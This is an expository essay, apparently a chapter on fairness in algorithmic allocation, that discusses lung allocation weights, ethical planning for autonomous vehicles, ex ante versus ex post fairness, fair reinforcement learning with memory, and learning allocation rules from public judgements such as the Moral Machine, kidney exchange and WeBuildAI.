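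The lung committee tested weights near these answers in simulations. Miller and Alcorn report 435 deaths on the waiting list under the old policy. With equal weights on survival before and after a transplant, deaths fell to 260 when closeness counted for 10 per cent, 269 at 15 per cent and 280 at 20 per cent. The median distance the lungs travelled rose from 195 nautical miles under the old policy to 353 with closeness at 10 per cent. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant would have reduced deaths to 231, but the committee kept the weights equal because this gave the best combined survival before and after transplantation. It also rejected the respondents' weight of about 12 per cent for past donors. Past donors rarely need a lung, and the extra weight would have had to come from another criterion.

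Some of the moral choices are made in setting the ratings. Points for survival after a transplant rise by the same amount for each expected day, but points for urgency rise faster as expected survival without a transplant gets shorter. Under the current formula, a candidate whose expected survival without a transplant falls from 210 days to 180 gains 1.2 points, while one whose expected survival falls from 30 days to zero gains 5.7. Miller and Alcorn explain that the committee regarded urgency as a matter of equity, because losing a day takes a quarter of the remaining chances from someone who can wait four days, but only a hundredth from someone who can wait a hundred.

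OPTN (2025) compared the two years after September 2023 with the two years before the new score and found that candidates of every blood type were getting transplants faster, and that death rates on the waiting list had fallen significantly for types B and O. The new score may not explain all of the fall in deaths, since OPTN/SRTR data show that deaths before transplantation had been declining modestly for a decade. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, finds that access seems to have improved for short candidates, women and some people with many antibodies.

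Transplant rates rose less for candidates with blood type O than for other candidates. Type O candidates can receive lungs only from type O donors, while other candidates can also receive type O lungs. OPTN changed the ratings for blood type in September 2023 to help type O candidates, but two years later it found that the gap in transplant rates was still wider than before the new score. Type O candidates already had the maximum rating, so changing the ratings alone could do little for them. The original analysis had suggested that a weight of about 5 per cent for blood type would best equalise transplant rates. In new simulations with weights of up to 50 per cent, higher weights narrowed the gap without changing total deaths or the typical travel distance much.

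One committee member suggested a floor, which would offer type O lungs to candidates of other blood types only if they passed a certain score. The chair said the committee could model a constraint, which would give type O lungs only to type O candidates. The member who proposed the floor still wanted very sick candidates of other types to have a chance, and the constraint would exclude them.

OPTN's board prioritised a different problem. Officials at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, had found that organ procurement organisations were increasingly skipping the ranked list, especially where distance and logistics had become harder to manage. Skipping the list also appeared to hurt type O candidates, who, according to figures presented to the committee, received 87 per cent of type O donors' lungs when the organisations followed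 the list and 78 per cent when they did not. In November 2025 the board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on closeness and cut every other weight in proportion. This lowered the weight on blood type from 5 to 4.72, just after the committee had proposed changes to help type O candidates.

According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, the lung committee unanimously opposed the change. In comments that OPTN collected until July 2026, the transplant programme at the University of Minnesota warned of more deaths among patients who are hard to match. The board argues that a ranking does little good if the people who place organs do not follow it. This is a legitimate reason to give logistics some weight, but it does not show that 15 per cent is the right amount. The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

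### Sharing out risk on the road

An automated vehicle distributes risk each time it chooses a path. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines a cap, a strict order and a weighted mixture in one planner. The software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model based on American crash records estimates the harm from speed, mass, angle and point of impact, but not from age or sex. It treats pedestrians and cyclists separately because no vehicle body protects them.

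The planner first looks for paths on which no risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level. If it finds any, it chooses among them by risk, comfort and speed of travel. If it finds none, it considers only risk. For example, it will stay behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed the maximum. The risk part of the score has four terms:

- the average risk across all road users;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
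- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power to reduce its influence;
- a deduction for people who are responsible for the danger, such as someone who breaks a traffic rule.

The third term is not quite the worst-off rule, because it ignores how likely the harm is. It is also another example of why weights are hard to interpret without knowing the scales of the terms. A collision with a harm of 0.5 and a probability of one in a thousand contributes 0.0005 to a person's risk, but 0.125 to the third term if the power is 3. Equal weights therefore give the third term far more influence.

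Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, which can cause levelling down. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 5, while another gives both a risk of 5. The first path scores 7 (an average of 3 plus a difference of 4), and the second scores 5 (an average of 5 plus no difference). Lower scores are better, so if the other terms are equal, the planner chooses the second path, which is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. To prevent this for any number of road users, the weight on differences must be at most half the weight on the average.

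The deduction for responsibility needs similar care. Geisslinger and colleagues intend it to give less weight to a responsible person's risk without ever rewarding the planner for endangering that person. But their formula divides the average risk by the number of road users, and not the deduction. With four road users and a deduction of 30 per cent, a responsible pedestrian's risk adds 25 per cent of its value through the average and subtracts 30 per cent through the deduction. The planner would therefore gain by increasing that risk, unless the other terms prevented this. Dividing the deduction by the number of road users as well solves the problem.

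They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish planner, which minimised only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the hundred highest risks in each group, the new planner exposed the vehicle to about as much risk as the selfish one did, and pedestrians and cyclists to much less. The harm in simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, but harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the new and selfish planners, and there were few accidents to compare. The other road users did not react to the vehicle, so the tests left out responsibility. The tests also did not include a planner that minimised only total risk, so they cannot show what the terms for equality and worst-case harm added.

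Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum risk to public agreement. Later, in 2024, Poszler, Geisslinger and Christoph Lütge proposed a five-step decision procedure for dangerous situations. It sets out the order of the steps and lists the terms that still need a technical definition.

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a rule with a single criterion in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). When a collision is unavoidable, the vehicle estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre for which the lowest chance is highest. Leben argued that people would agree to this rule if they did not know which person in the collision they would be. Geoff Keeling objected in 2018 that the rule gives too much weight to the person with the lowest chance.

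Consider a vehicle that must swerve left or right. If it swerves left, a pedestrian has a 10 per cent chance of survival and five other people have 20 per cent each. If it swerves right, the pedestrian has 9 per cent and the others have 95 per cent each. Leben's rule requires swerving left, although on average about one person would survive on the left and nearly five on the right. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would have an 18 per cent chance of survival on the left and 81 per cent on the right. Leben can answer that the people choosing the rule should not rely on such odds, as Rawls held for the principles of a just society. That answer is harder to accept here, because the rule itself compares probabilities. A vehicle is also unlikely to estimate survival accurately enough to tell 9 per cent from 10. Leben's rule is more plausible with a limit on how much others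 must lose, but adding that limit turns it into one of the combined rules above.

### Whether weights hide the moral choice

The main objection to weighted scores is that they hide a moral choice in a number. A weight of 23.61 looks like the result of a calculation, and a patient can't tell from it who gains and who loses. Das warns that a "veneer of objectivity" can also conceal bias. In the lung score, saving the sickest patients still conflicts with getting the most years from each lung. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* points out that these aims also conflicted in the previous lung score.

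Defenders reply that explicit weights let people dispute the choice. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021), the study of the old American policy, describes the argument that a points system makes the importance of each factor easier to see. Its results support that argument, because the old classes had given closeness an unstated weight of 81 per cent. Once the weights were explicit, patients could object to a change of five points. Valapour et al. add that OPTN can adjust each part of the score separately as the transplant community's values change.

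But publishing the weights is not enough, as the 2026 change shows. It raised the weight on closeness from 10 to 15 and introduced a new scale for converting distance into points. A candidate whose hospital is 1,000 nautical miles from the donor instead of 400 used to lose about 1.3 points and now loses 9. In the score, that extra distance used to count as much as three months of expected survival after a transplant, and now counts as much as nearly two years. Several of the patients who wrote to OPTN objected to the five-point increase in the weight, which greatly understates the change for people far from a donor.

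Designers can make the choice easier to see by publishing such exchange rates alongside the weights. For example, being under 18 at registration is worth the same number of points as four years of expected survival after the transplant, and having donated an organ is worth the same as one year. While developing the score, OPTN also put an interactive tool online that let anyone change parts of the policy and see how sample candidates' rankings changed.

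## Applying the rule to repeated decisions and uncertain outcomes

The van timetables so far covered a single week and had known results. A real dispatch system makes decisions every day, often before anyone knows how they will turn out. It can try to even out people's chances, what they get each day, or the total they receive over many days. A plan that achieves one of these may fail at another.

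### Diamond's coin

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the van's one free seat on Saturday, and it is worth the same to each. The system could give it to Ana or toss a coin. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case of this kind against Harsanyi's argument for the sum rule. The toss seems better because it gives Ben a chance, but under Harsanyi's assumptions it is not. Under those assumptions, the value of a prospect is the average value of its possible results, so if it is just as good for Ben to travel as for Ana, the toss has the same value as giving Ana the seat.

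In his 1975 reply, Harsanyi doubted that lotteries make an allocation fairer. He added that if equal chances did matter, everyone had already had them, because each of us had the same chance of being born in any person's position. This is hard to accept as a defence of a dispatch system. If Ana got the seat every Saturday, Ben would hardly be satisfied to hear that he had once had an equal chance of being born in her position.

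A better defence of expected utility counts fairness as part of the outcomes. Staying at home after losing a fair toss may be better for Ben than staying at home because the system never considered him. He may resent it less, or he may have a claim to equal treatment, as Broome holds. The toss then has a higher average value, and Harsanyi's assumptions still hold. But a table that lists only who travelled is no longer enough, because the numbers must also reflect how the system decided.

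Preferring the toss creates a practical problem too, which the economist Mark Machina illustrated in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. Suppose Ana wins the toss. Ben can object that the choice is once again between giving Ana the seat for certain and tossing a coin, and that the rule favours tossing. A system that considers only people's future chances would keep tossing and never fill the seat. To avoid this, it has to record that Ben has already had his chance.

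### Fair prospects and fair results

Diamond's objection concerns ex ante fairness, the fairness of people's prospects before the outcome is settled. Ex post fairness is the fairness of the final results. Mongin and Pivato (2018) make the same distinction for the Pareto principle, which can apply to people's agreement about prospects or about final results. The next table compares three plans for Saturday, counting each trip as one point.

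| Plan | Ana's chance of a trip | Ben's chance of a trip | Lower of the two chances | Average trips for whoever gets fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ana the only seat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the only seat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for two seats or none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three plans provide one trip on average, so the sum rule ranks them equally. A worst-off rule for prospects ranks the two coin tosses equally, although only one of them guarantees that Ana and Ben end up equal. A worst-off rule for results ranks tossing for the only seat and giving it to Ana equally. Someone who thinks each plan in the table is better than the one above it has to care about both prospects and results.

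The two kinds of fairness can also conflict. Suppose the van has five spare hours on Saturday, when rain and dry weather are equally likely. Each hour is worth 4 points to Ana and 1 to Ben if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry. A system that waits for the weather and then applies the worst-off rule gives one hour to whoever benefits more per hour and four to the other, so each gets 4 points. A system that applies the rule on Friday to their expected points promises all five hours to Ana if it rains and to Ben if it doesn't. Each can then expect 10 points, but on Saturday one of them will have 20 and the other nothing.

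The sum rule gives all the hours to whoever benefits more, whether applied on Friday or Saturday. *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) proves that if a rule satisfies the Pareto condition and the timing of the decision makes no difference, the rule must be utilitarian, as the sum rule is. A weaker timing condition requires, roughly, that deciding early never worsens anyone's prospects. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy it along with the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The product rule is neither, so deciding early under it must sometimes worsen someone's prospects.

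Ana and Ben would both vote for the Friday plan, so an egalitarian would find it awkward to reject. The economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that such agreement should count for less than it seems to, because it depends on neither person knowing who will lose. If they knew the weather, one of them would oppose the plan. For each possible result, he proposed finding the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averaging those levels. If we measure that level with the worst-off rule, the Friday plan scores 0 and waiting scores 4. If we use the sum of square roots, a milder form of priority, the Friday plan scores 5 and ranks above waiting.

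Fleurbaey's method also removes the prioritarian's difficulty with Cal's choice between 40 points for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 100. With only one person to consider, the equally good level is Cal's own welfare, so the gamble scores 50 and the certain option scores 40. But a bystander can now change the result. If the system also counts someone who has 100 points whatever happens, and uses square roots, the gamble scores 62.5 and the certain option scores 66.6. A designer who adopts the method therefore has to decide carefully whom to include, as with the rank-weighted rules.

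Agreement about prospects is an even weaker reason to choose a plan when people disagree about the probabilities. If Ana is 80 per cent sure of rain and Ben is 80 per cent sure of dry weather, each expects 16 points from the Friday plan, or 32 together, but the plan delivers a total of 20 whatever the weather. Mongin and Pivato consider such cases, where probabilities are people's own judgements, a more general difficulty for Harsanyi's theorems than Sen's objections. A system that uses one forecast for everybody avoids the contradiction but overrides what at least one of them believes.

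### Four orders of adding up

Repeating the decision reduces the conflict, because if Ana and Ben follow the Friday plan every week, rain and dry weather will tend to balance out. Over ten Saturdays, though, there is still an 11 per cent chance that one of them gets the van at least eight times. How much this matters depends on whether the system evaluates fairness for each Saturday separately or for all ten together.

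A system that makes repeated decisions under uncertainty has to combine welfare across people, over time and over the possible results of chance. Hall and colleagues show that the order of these steps matters. In their example, two people, again called Ana and Ben, have to do a task twice. If one person does it alone, that person bears a burden of 10 and the other bears none. If they split it, each bears a burden of 8. The designer wants to protect whoever bears the larger burden, so lower scores are better.

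| Policy | Expected costs, round by round | Actual costs, round by round | Expected totals | Actual totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | **16** | 16 | 16 |
| Toss a coin each round | **10** | 20 | **10** | 15 |
| Take turns, with Ana first | 20 | 20 | **10** | **10** |
| Toss a coin for who goes first, then take turns | **10** | 20 | **10** | **10** |

Tossing a coin each round to decide who does the task scores 10, 15 or 20, depending on how the rule is applied. Each person's expected cost is 5 per round, so adding the larger expected cost from each round gives 10. One person actually bears a cost of 10 in each round, so adding the larger actual cost from each round gives 20. Over both rounds, each person's expected total is 10, so the larger expected total is also 10. The larger actual total is 20 half the time, when one person does the task twice, and 10 half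 the time, when each does it once, for an average of 15.

Each column expresses a different moral view:

- Under **expected costs, round by round**, everyone should have an equal chance each time. Taking turns does badly because everyone knows in advance who will do the task in each round. Past bad luck earns nobody any relief.
- Under **actual costs, round by round**, nobody should be much worse off than anyone else at any time, and later relief does not make up for it. This is the only view that favours splitting the task, even though splitting costs each person 16 instead of 10.
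- Under **expected totals**, people should face the same prospects over the whole period. If the coin then gives Ben the task twice, he has no complaint.
- Under **actual totals**, people should end up equal over the whole period, so whoever had bad luck in the first round must get relief in the second.

The round-by-round view of actual losses looks wasteful here, but it is plausible when a loss can't be made up for later. For example, a household that freezes in January gains little from a warm house in June. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie gave another reason for this view in 1989. He imagined a feudal society in which lords and peasants change places every few years. Their lives as a whole may be equally good, but many people would still object to the inequality at each moment.

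Under the sum rule, splitting twice produces a total burden of 32 and every other policy produces 20, regardless of the order in which we add. Under the worst-off rule, a score based on people's expected outcomes is never worse than the matching score based on their actual outcomes. An operator who publishes only expected figures can therefore make a system look fairer than its users will find it. If the designer is unsure which view to take, tossing a coin for who goes first and then taking turns does at least as well as the other policies on three of the four views.

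The order of multiplying and averaging can also reverse the product rule's choice. *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) compares a policy that always yields (5, 5) with one that yields (11, 0) or (0, 11) with equal probability. If we multiply the expected amounts, the random policy wins by 30.25 to 25. If we multiply the actual amounts and then average, it loses by 0 to 25. Chouaki and colleagues prefer the second calculation because the random policy is fair only on average and unfair in every run.

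A designer who insists on fair results by applying the product rule to actual amounts will sometimes have to reject a policy that improves one person's prospects and worsens no one's. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 each for certain, and another gives them (0, 20) or (20, 2) with equal probability. The second policy gives the first person the same expected amount and the other person 11 instead of 10, but the rule still rejects it.

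### Why a fair system needs a memory

In the two-round example, a system meant to equalise actual totals needs a record in round two of who did the task in round one. Standard planning software leaves that information out. It chooses an action based only on the present state, such as the position of each van and the requests waiting. If the state is the same, it makes the same choice whether Ana or Ben lost out yesterday.

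A system that maximises a simple total can ignore past gains, because they add the same amount to every option. Under the worst-off rule, past gains can change which option is best. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an assistant that buys a household's desserts. Whether it should buy one person's favourite this week depends on whose favourite it bought last week.

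Fixed weights cannot replace this memory. Fan and colleagues describe a delivery company whose software neglects some districts. When the engineers give those districts more weight, the software starts to neglect others. Likewise, any difference in weight between Ana and Ben would give the van's single free seat to the same person every Saturday, and reversing the weights would only change who stays at home.

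The usual remedy is to add each person's running total to the state and then plan backwards from the last round in the ordinary way. Suppose the totals after round one are 10 for Ana and 0 for Ben. The largest total after round two will be 10 if Ben does the task, 18 if they split it, and 20 if Ana does it, so the system gives it to Ben. If they split the task in round one, the best that round two can achieve is 16. The system should therefore give the task to one person in round one and to the other in round two. Hall and colleagues show that only the actual-totals view needs this addition. For the other three views, a policy that depends only on the current state and the time can do as well as any other.

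Recording each person's total makes the state much larger. If three riders can each have had between 0 and 10 trips, there are 1,331 possible sets of totals. After 100 weeks with up to one trip per rider each week, there are more than a million. Some rules need less information. The worst-off rule needs only the gaps between people, because adding the same amount to every total doesn't change its choice. The product rule needs the totals themselves, because a one-trip gap matters much more between totals of 1 and 2 than between 50 and 51.

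Even with a full record, the best policy can be hard to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that, assuming the computer science conjecture P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected product of actual totals. The problem is hard even when nothing is random. If goods arrive one at a time and the system gives each to somebody, finding the best policy amounts to dividing indivisible goods by the product rule, which is known to be hard. The product of expected totals is much easier to maximize, because a policy can use lotteries to smooth out the indivisible goods. Ex ante fairness is therefore often easier to compute, but ease of computation is a poor reason to prefer it.

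### Learning a fair policy

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. Fan and colleagues adapt a standard method, Q-learning, to estimate future rewards separately for each person. Before each action, the software adds each person's past rewards to their estimated future rewards, then chooses the action that gives the highest product of these totals. In two simulated environments, this did considerably better than fixed weights or random mixtures of policies that each served one person. It also did better than using the same estimates without past rewards. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, but not that they lead to the best policy.

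*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reduce the experience such software needs. The learner keeps a running total of what each person has received. After every real decision, it also calculates what the result would have been if those totals had been different, and learns from these hypothetical cases. This works because the software can know how the totals change without knowing how the rest of the world does.

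One test of the method used a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers, who are not always at the counter. The shop wastes a doughnut if it picks someone who is absent. Over 100 rounds, the method achieved a higher product-rule score than the other learning methods tested. A neural network that had to form its own memory came to approximate the history, and it learned to avoid waste sooner. In a second simulation, a bank had to make a 10 per cent profit while keeping the numbers of loans to two groups close together. All the methods made the profit, and the one with imaginary cases kept the numbers closest.

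Mandal and Gan use a different approach for the worst-off rule, the product rule and the generalised Gini rule. Their software plays many episodes of the same task. Before each episode, it picks the most favourable model of the world that fits the evidence so far and follows the policy that would be best if that model were true. If the model is too optimistic, the results show this. For all three rules, they prove a limit on the total shortfall that grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes halves the limit on the average shortfall. But they apply the rules to expected totals within an episode, so tossing a coin each round would satisfy them, and nobody is compensated in one episode for bad luck in another.

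Familiar learning methods can fail to find a fair policy. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) examines a system that gives one point at a time to either of two people and tries to maximise the lower of their expected totals. A common method estimates what each person will receive under the current policy, then switches to whatever looks best given those estimates. If the policy always favours Ana, the estimates show that she will have plenty, so the method switches entirely to Ben, and then back to Ana for the same reason. Unless the system heavily discounts the future, the switching never stops. The method never finds the best fixed policy, which is to choose each person half the time.

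Cousins and colleagues then add an action that gives Ana and Ben two thirds of a point each. This is now the best choice every time, but neither would have much reason to try it if they took turns exploring for their own benefit. A head start also changes what is fair. Suppose Ana begins one point ahead and each later step counts for 90 per cent of the one before. Ana should then get the point 44 per cent of the time and Ben 56 per cent. An observer who sees the system favour Ben one day therefore needs to know the policy and where everyone started to tell whether it has made a mistake.

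When several machines share the work, each may have access to only part of the record. Chouaki and colleagues trained a simulated fleet to deliver limited supplies so that each type of household got the same proportion in every run. A version in which each vehicle tracked only its own deliveries was as fair as one in which every vehicle had the fleet's total, and more efficient. The first version works only if the designer can translate the fleet's goal into separate goals for the vehicles.

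### Spare buses for a city and a suburb

Hall and colleagues tested the four orders in a simulation of public transport. An operator has six buses in a city and three in a suburb, and each day it allocates four spares between the two zones. Demand in the city switches unpredictably between moderate and high, and buses sometimes need a day of maintenance. The simulation measures welfare as the total waiting time that the spares save in each zone.

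Without spares, passengers wait 5 minutes on average in the city and 10 in the suburb. Two spares in each zone would reduce this to 3.75 and 6 minutes. The suburb gains more per passenger, but the city has many more passengers. The worst-off rule here uses the existing service as the fallback and protects the zone that gains less from the spares, even if that zone already has the shorter wait. It does not count the fact that the suburb's wait without spares is twice the city's.

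Under the sum rule, the order made no difference and the city gained more than the suburb. The worst-off rule narrowed the gap, but the four versions behaved differently over a simulated week:

- The version based on actual daily results tried to equalise the zones every day. On busy days in the city, it sent more buses to the suburb to match the city's gains. Over the week, both zones saved less time than under the other versions.
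- The two versions based on expectations sent more buses to the city on busy days and compensated the suburb on quieter ones. In a typical week, with high demand about a quarter of the time, the zones ended up nearly equal. When every day was busy, the quiet days never came and the suburb ended far behind.
- The version based on actual totals kept track of what each zone had already gained and adjusted to it. It greatly reduced the final gap in both kinds of week.

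The last version seems the best choice if time a passenger saves on Monday can make up for time lost on Friday. A suburban commuter who misses a job interview during a busy week may disagree, and the total minutes saved by the zone will not reflect the missed interview.

### When compensation is always tomorrow

Compensation also requires the system to carry out its plans. Many controllers use model predictive control, in which they plan several hours ahead, carry out only the first step, then measure what happened and plan again. This corrects forecasting errors, but it can postpone a promised benefit indefinitely.

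Suppose a controller assigns a repeated task to Ana or Ben, planning two days ahead to minimise the larger of their total burdens. "Ana today, Ben tomorrow" is a very good plan. The controller gives Ana the task and makes a new two-day plan the next day. If it has no record of the previous day, the same plan scores just as well, and Ana may do the task every day.

Running totals are not always enough to prevent this. With Ana at 10 and Ben at 0, the best two-day plan is for Ben to do the task once and for them to split it once, which leaves both at 18. The order doesn't affect how good the plan is, so the controller may start with the split, which brings the totals to 18 and 8. When it replans, the best plan is again one split and one turn for Ben. If the split always comes first, Ana stays 10 points behind forever. A tie-breaking rule that puts compensation first would solve the problem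 in this case.

Hall and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulation of households with batteries on a shared electricity grid. Under the worst-off rule, the controller's plan gave one household no energy from the grid in the first few hours and made up for it later. They warn that if the controller keeps replanning, such a household may never get its energy.

They then reduced the capacity of one power line for six hours, which directly affected three households. In the initial plan, the product and worst-off rules spread the cost over everyone, while the sum rule left nearly all of it with those three. In the actual results, however, the household with the most demand behind the line, which also found it especially inconvenient to shift its use, bore an even larger cost under the worst-off rule than under the sum rule. Total costs were also 13 per cent higher under the worst-off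 rule and 4 per cent higher under the product rule. The designer had chosen the worst-off rule to protect households like this one, but it failed to do so here.

One alternative is to apply the rule to each hour instead of to the totals over the plan. Hall and colleagues note that this gives up some chances to compensate people later, but it is easier to explain to someone whose lights are out while a neighbour's are on. It also guarantees that, if every plan must end at the best steady allocation, the long-run average score will be at least as good as that allocation's. Nobody has yet proved a comparable result for rules applied to totals. Controllers that adjust continuously to measurements guarantee a fair allocation only once conditions have settled, and they do not compensate anyone for what happened before.

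### How often to check and how far back to look

A system can end with equal totals after treating one side badly for a long time. Alamdari and colleagues imagine two countries that each receive 40,000 doses of vaccine over four months. In one schedule, each country gets 10,000 doses a month. In the other, the first country gets all the doses for the first two months and the second gets all of them for the last two. Both schedules pass a fairness check at the end, but halfway through the second schedule one country has 40,000 doses and the other has none, and people may have died waiting. The designer can require the system to pass a check every month, at every step, or after some event, such as the delivery of each million doses.

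The opposite question is when to stop counting. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting old gains fade:

new total = γ × old total + latest gain,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the system looks only at the present, and at γ = 1 it remembers everything. For a van with weekly decisions, a trip counts half as much after about 7 weeks if γ is 0.9, and after about 69 weeks if γ is 0.99.

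Fading keeps the totals below a fixed limit, which makes them easier to learn from. Kumar and Yeoh tested this in a simulation where ten people competed for two items at each step, and two of the people nearly always valued the items highly. Software with a complete memory learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than software with no memory. With fading totals, it learned to share fairly even in the longest episodes. A γ of 0.9 was enough for the product rule. The worst-off rule needed 0.99 because its score changes only when the worst-off person's position does, which gives the software less frequent feedback.

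These results are a good reason to use fading totals in a learning system that runs for a long time, but not a moral reason to forget. Kumar and Yeoh also cite psychological research showing that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily, but it matters who is doing the forgiving. With γ at 0.9, if a company puts off compensating Cal for 22 weeks, the debt shrinks to about a tenth of its original size, although Cal has received nothing. Fading suits ordinary luck, such as who got the van on a sunny day. A debt from a broken promise should stay on a separate record until the company has paid it.

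### People who arrive or leave

Counting every past allocation can be unfair to existing members when someone joins. Kumar and Yeoh describe a person who has been the only participant for ten rounds when another arrives. If Ana has had one van trip a week for ten weeks and Ben then joins, a worst-off rule that counts every trip equally gives Ben the next ten. Ana can object that nobody went without because of her early trips. If past trips instead lose 10% of their weight each week (γ = 0.9), Ben gets the next five before Ana gets another.

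Fading reduces the problem but doesn't address Ana's objection, because the number of trips Ben gets still depends on a setting unrelated to why he was absent. If he lived elsewhere, the system could count only the trips since he joined, and neither rider would owe the other anything. If the company had refused to serve his street, he would have a much better claim to catch up. The running total is the same in both cases, so the designer has to record the reason for the absence or let a person decide. Counting only the trips since a rider joined also creates a loophole if someone who has already had plenty of trips can open a new account and count as a newcomer.

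The case for taking turns is weaker when the arrangement may end early. Suppose Ana does the task in round one and the arrangement may end before Ben's turn. Taking turns leaves at least one of them with a total burden of 10 whether or not it ends early. Splitting the task gives each person a burden of 8 if it ends early and 16 if it doesn't. If the designer wants to keep the larger of their actual totals as low as possible on average, splitting is better once the chance of an early end exceeds 75 per cent. Below that, taking turns is better by this measure, but Ana may still end up having done all the work. And if the system allocates livers, a patient it passes over this month may die before a later allocation can make up for it.

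## Deciding whose idea of fairness the machine follows

Ana, Ben and Cal could agree on every number in the van table and on what each rule assumes, and still want different rules. Self-interest explains some of their disagreement, since the sum rule suits Ana and the worst-off rule suits Cal. But people with nothing to gain also disagree about fairness, so the company needs a procedure for choosing the rule.

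### Learning the rule from people's judgements

One procedure is to ask many people what the machine should do in particular cases and fit a rule to their answers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that put such cases to visitors, showing them a driverless car about to crash and asking which of two groups it should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, such as the number of people in each group, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the other factors. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage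 points more likely to be spared than old ones.

Preferences varied between countries around these averages. The researchers sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America and France. Countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, so if a car learned from the pooled answers, some countries would have more than 4,000 times as much influence as others.

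Visitors to the site also chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what a society prefers. A representative sample would fix that problem, but some widespread preferences would still be hard to defend. Visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people, and the preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. A machine trained on these answers would further disadvantage people who are already disadvantaged. In 2017 a German ethics commission had proposed prohibiting any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest on the site. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers must follow the public on this, but they expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. Anyone who sets a rule against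 public opinion should be ready to explain it.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave learned judgements a more limited role. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. When several sets tied, the researchers used public judgements to choose between them.

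The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which facts about a patient should and should not count. They kept the three most popular answers, which were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably made it more popular. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness won 94 per cent of the comparisons. A 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission won 6 per cent.

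The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance that people choose patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ),

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two patients' scores. The most popular patient scored 1. A patient who differed only in having skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, so the model predicts that 81 per cent of people would choose the first. It does not follow that saving the first patient is worth four times as much. If nearly everyone had a slight preference for the first patient, the ratio of the scores would be larger still, because the scores reflect how many people agree and not how much they think is at stake. Nor had anyone compared saving one patient with saving two. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties.

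Even this limited use of the scores greatly changed who found a match. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. But the scores made the most popular type of patient nearly twice as likely to find a match as the least popular, when all types had about the same chance without them. Most of the difference was among patients whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with type O. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed almost nothing. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange, and say patients, donors and hospital staff should help set the scores used there.

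In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) involved people the system would affect. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors, such as grocery shops, to organisations that distribute it. Its staff had assigned donations by hand, often choosing whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to areas of greater need could mean longer drives for volunteers.

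Over a year, 23 staff members, volunteers, donors and representatives of recipient organisations took part. Each compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since their last donation. The researchers trained a separate model of each person's judgements, though participants could write a scoring rule instead. For every donation, each person's model ranks all the organisations. The software combines these rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an organisation one point for each organisation ranked below it and adds up the points across all the rankings. A dispatcher then chooses from the top twelve. In a test on past donations, the software distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency.

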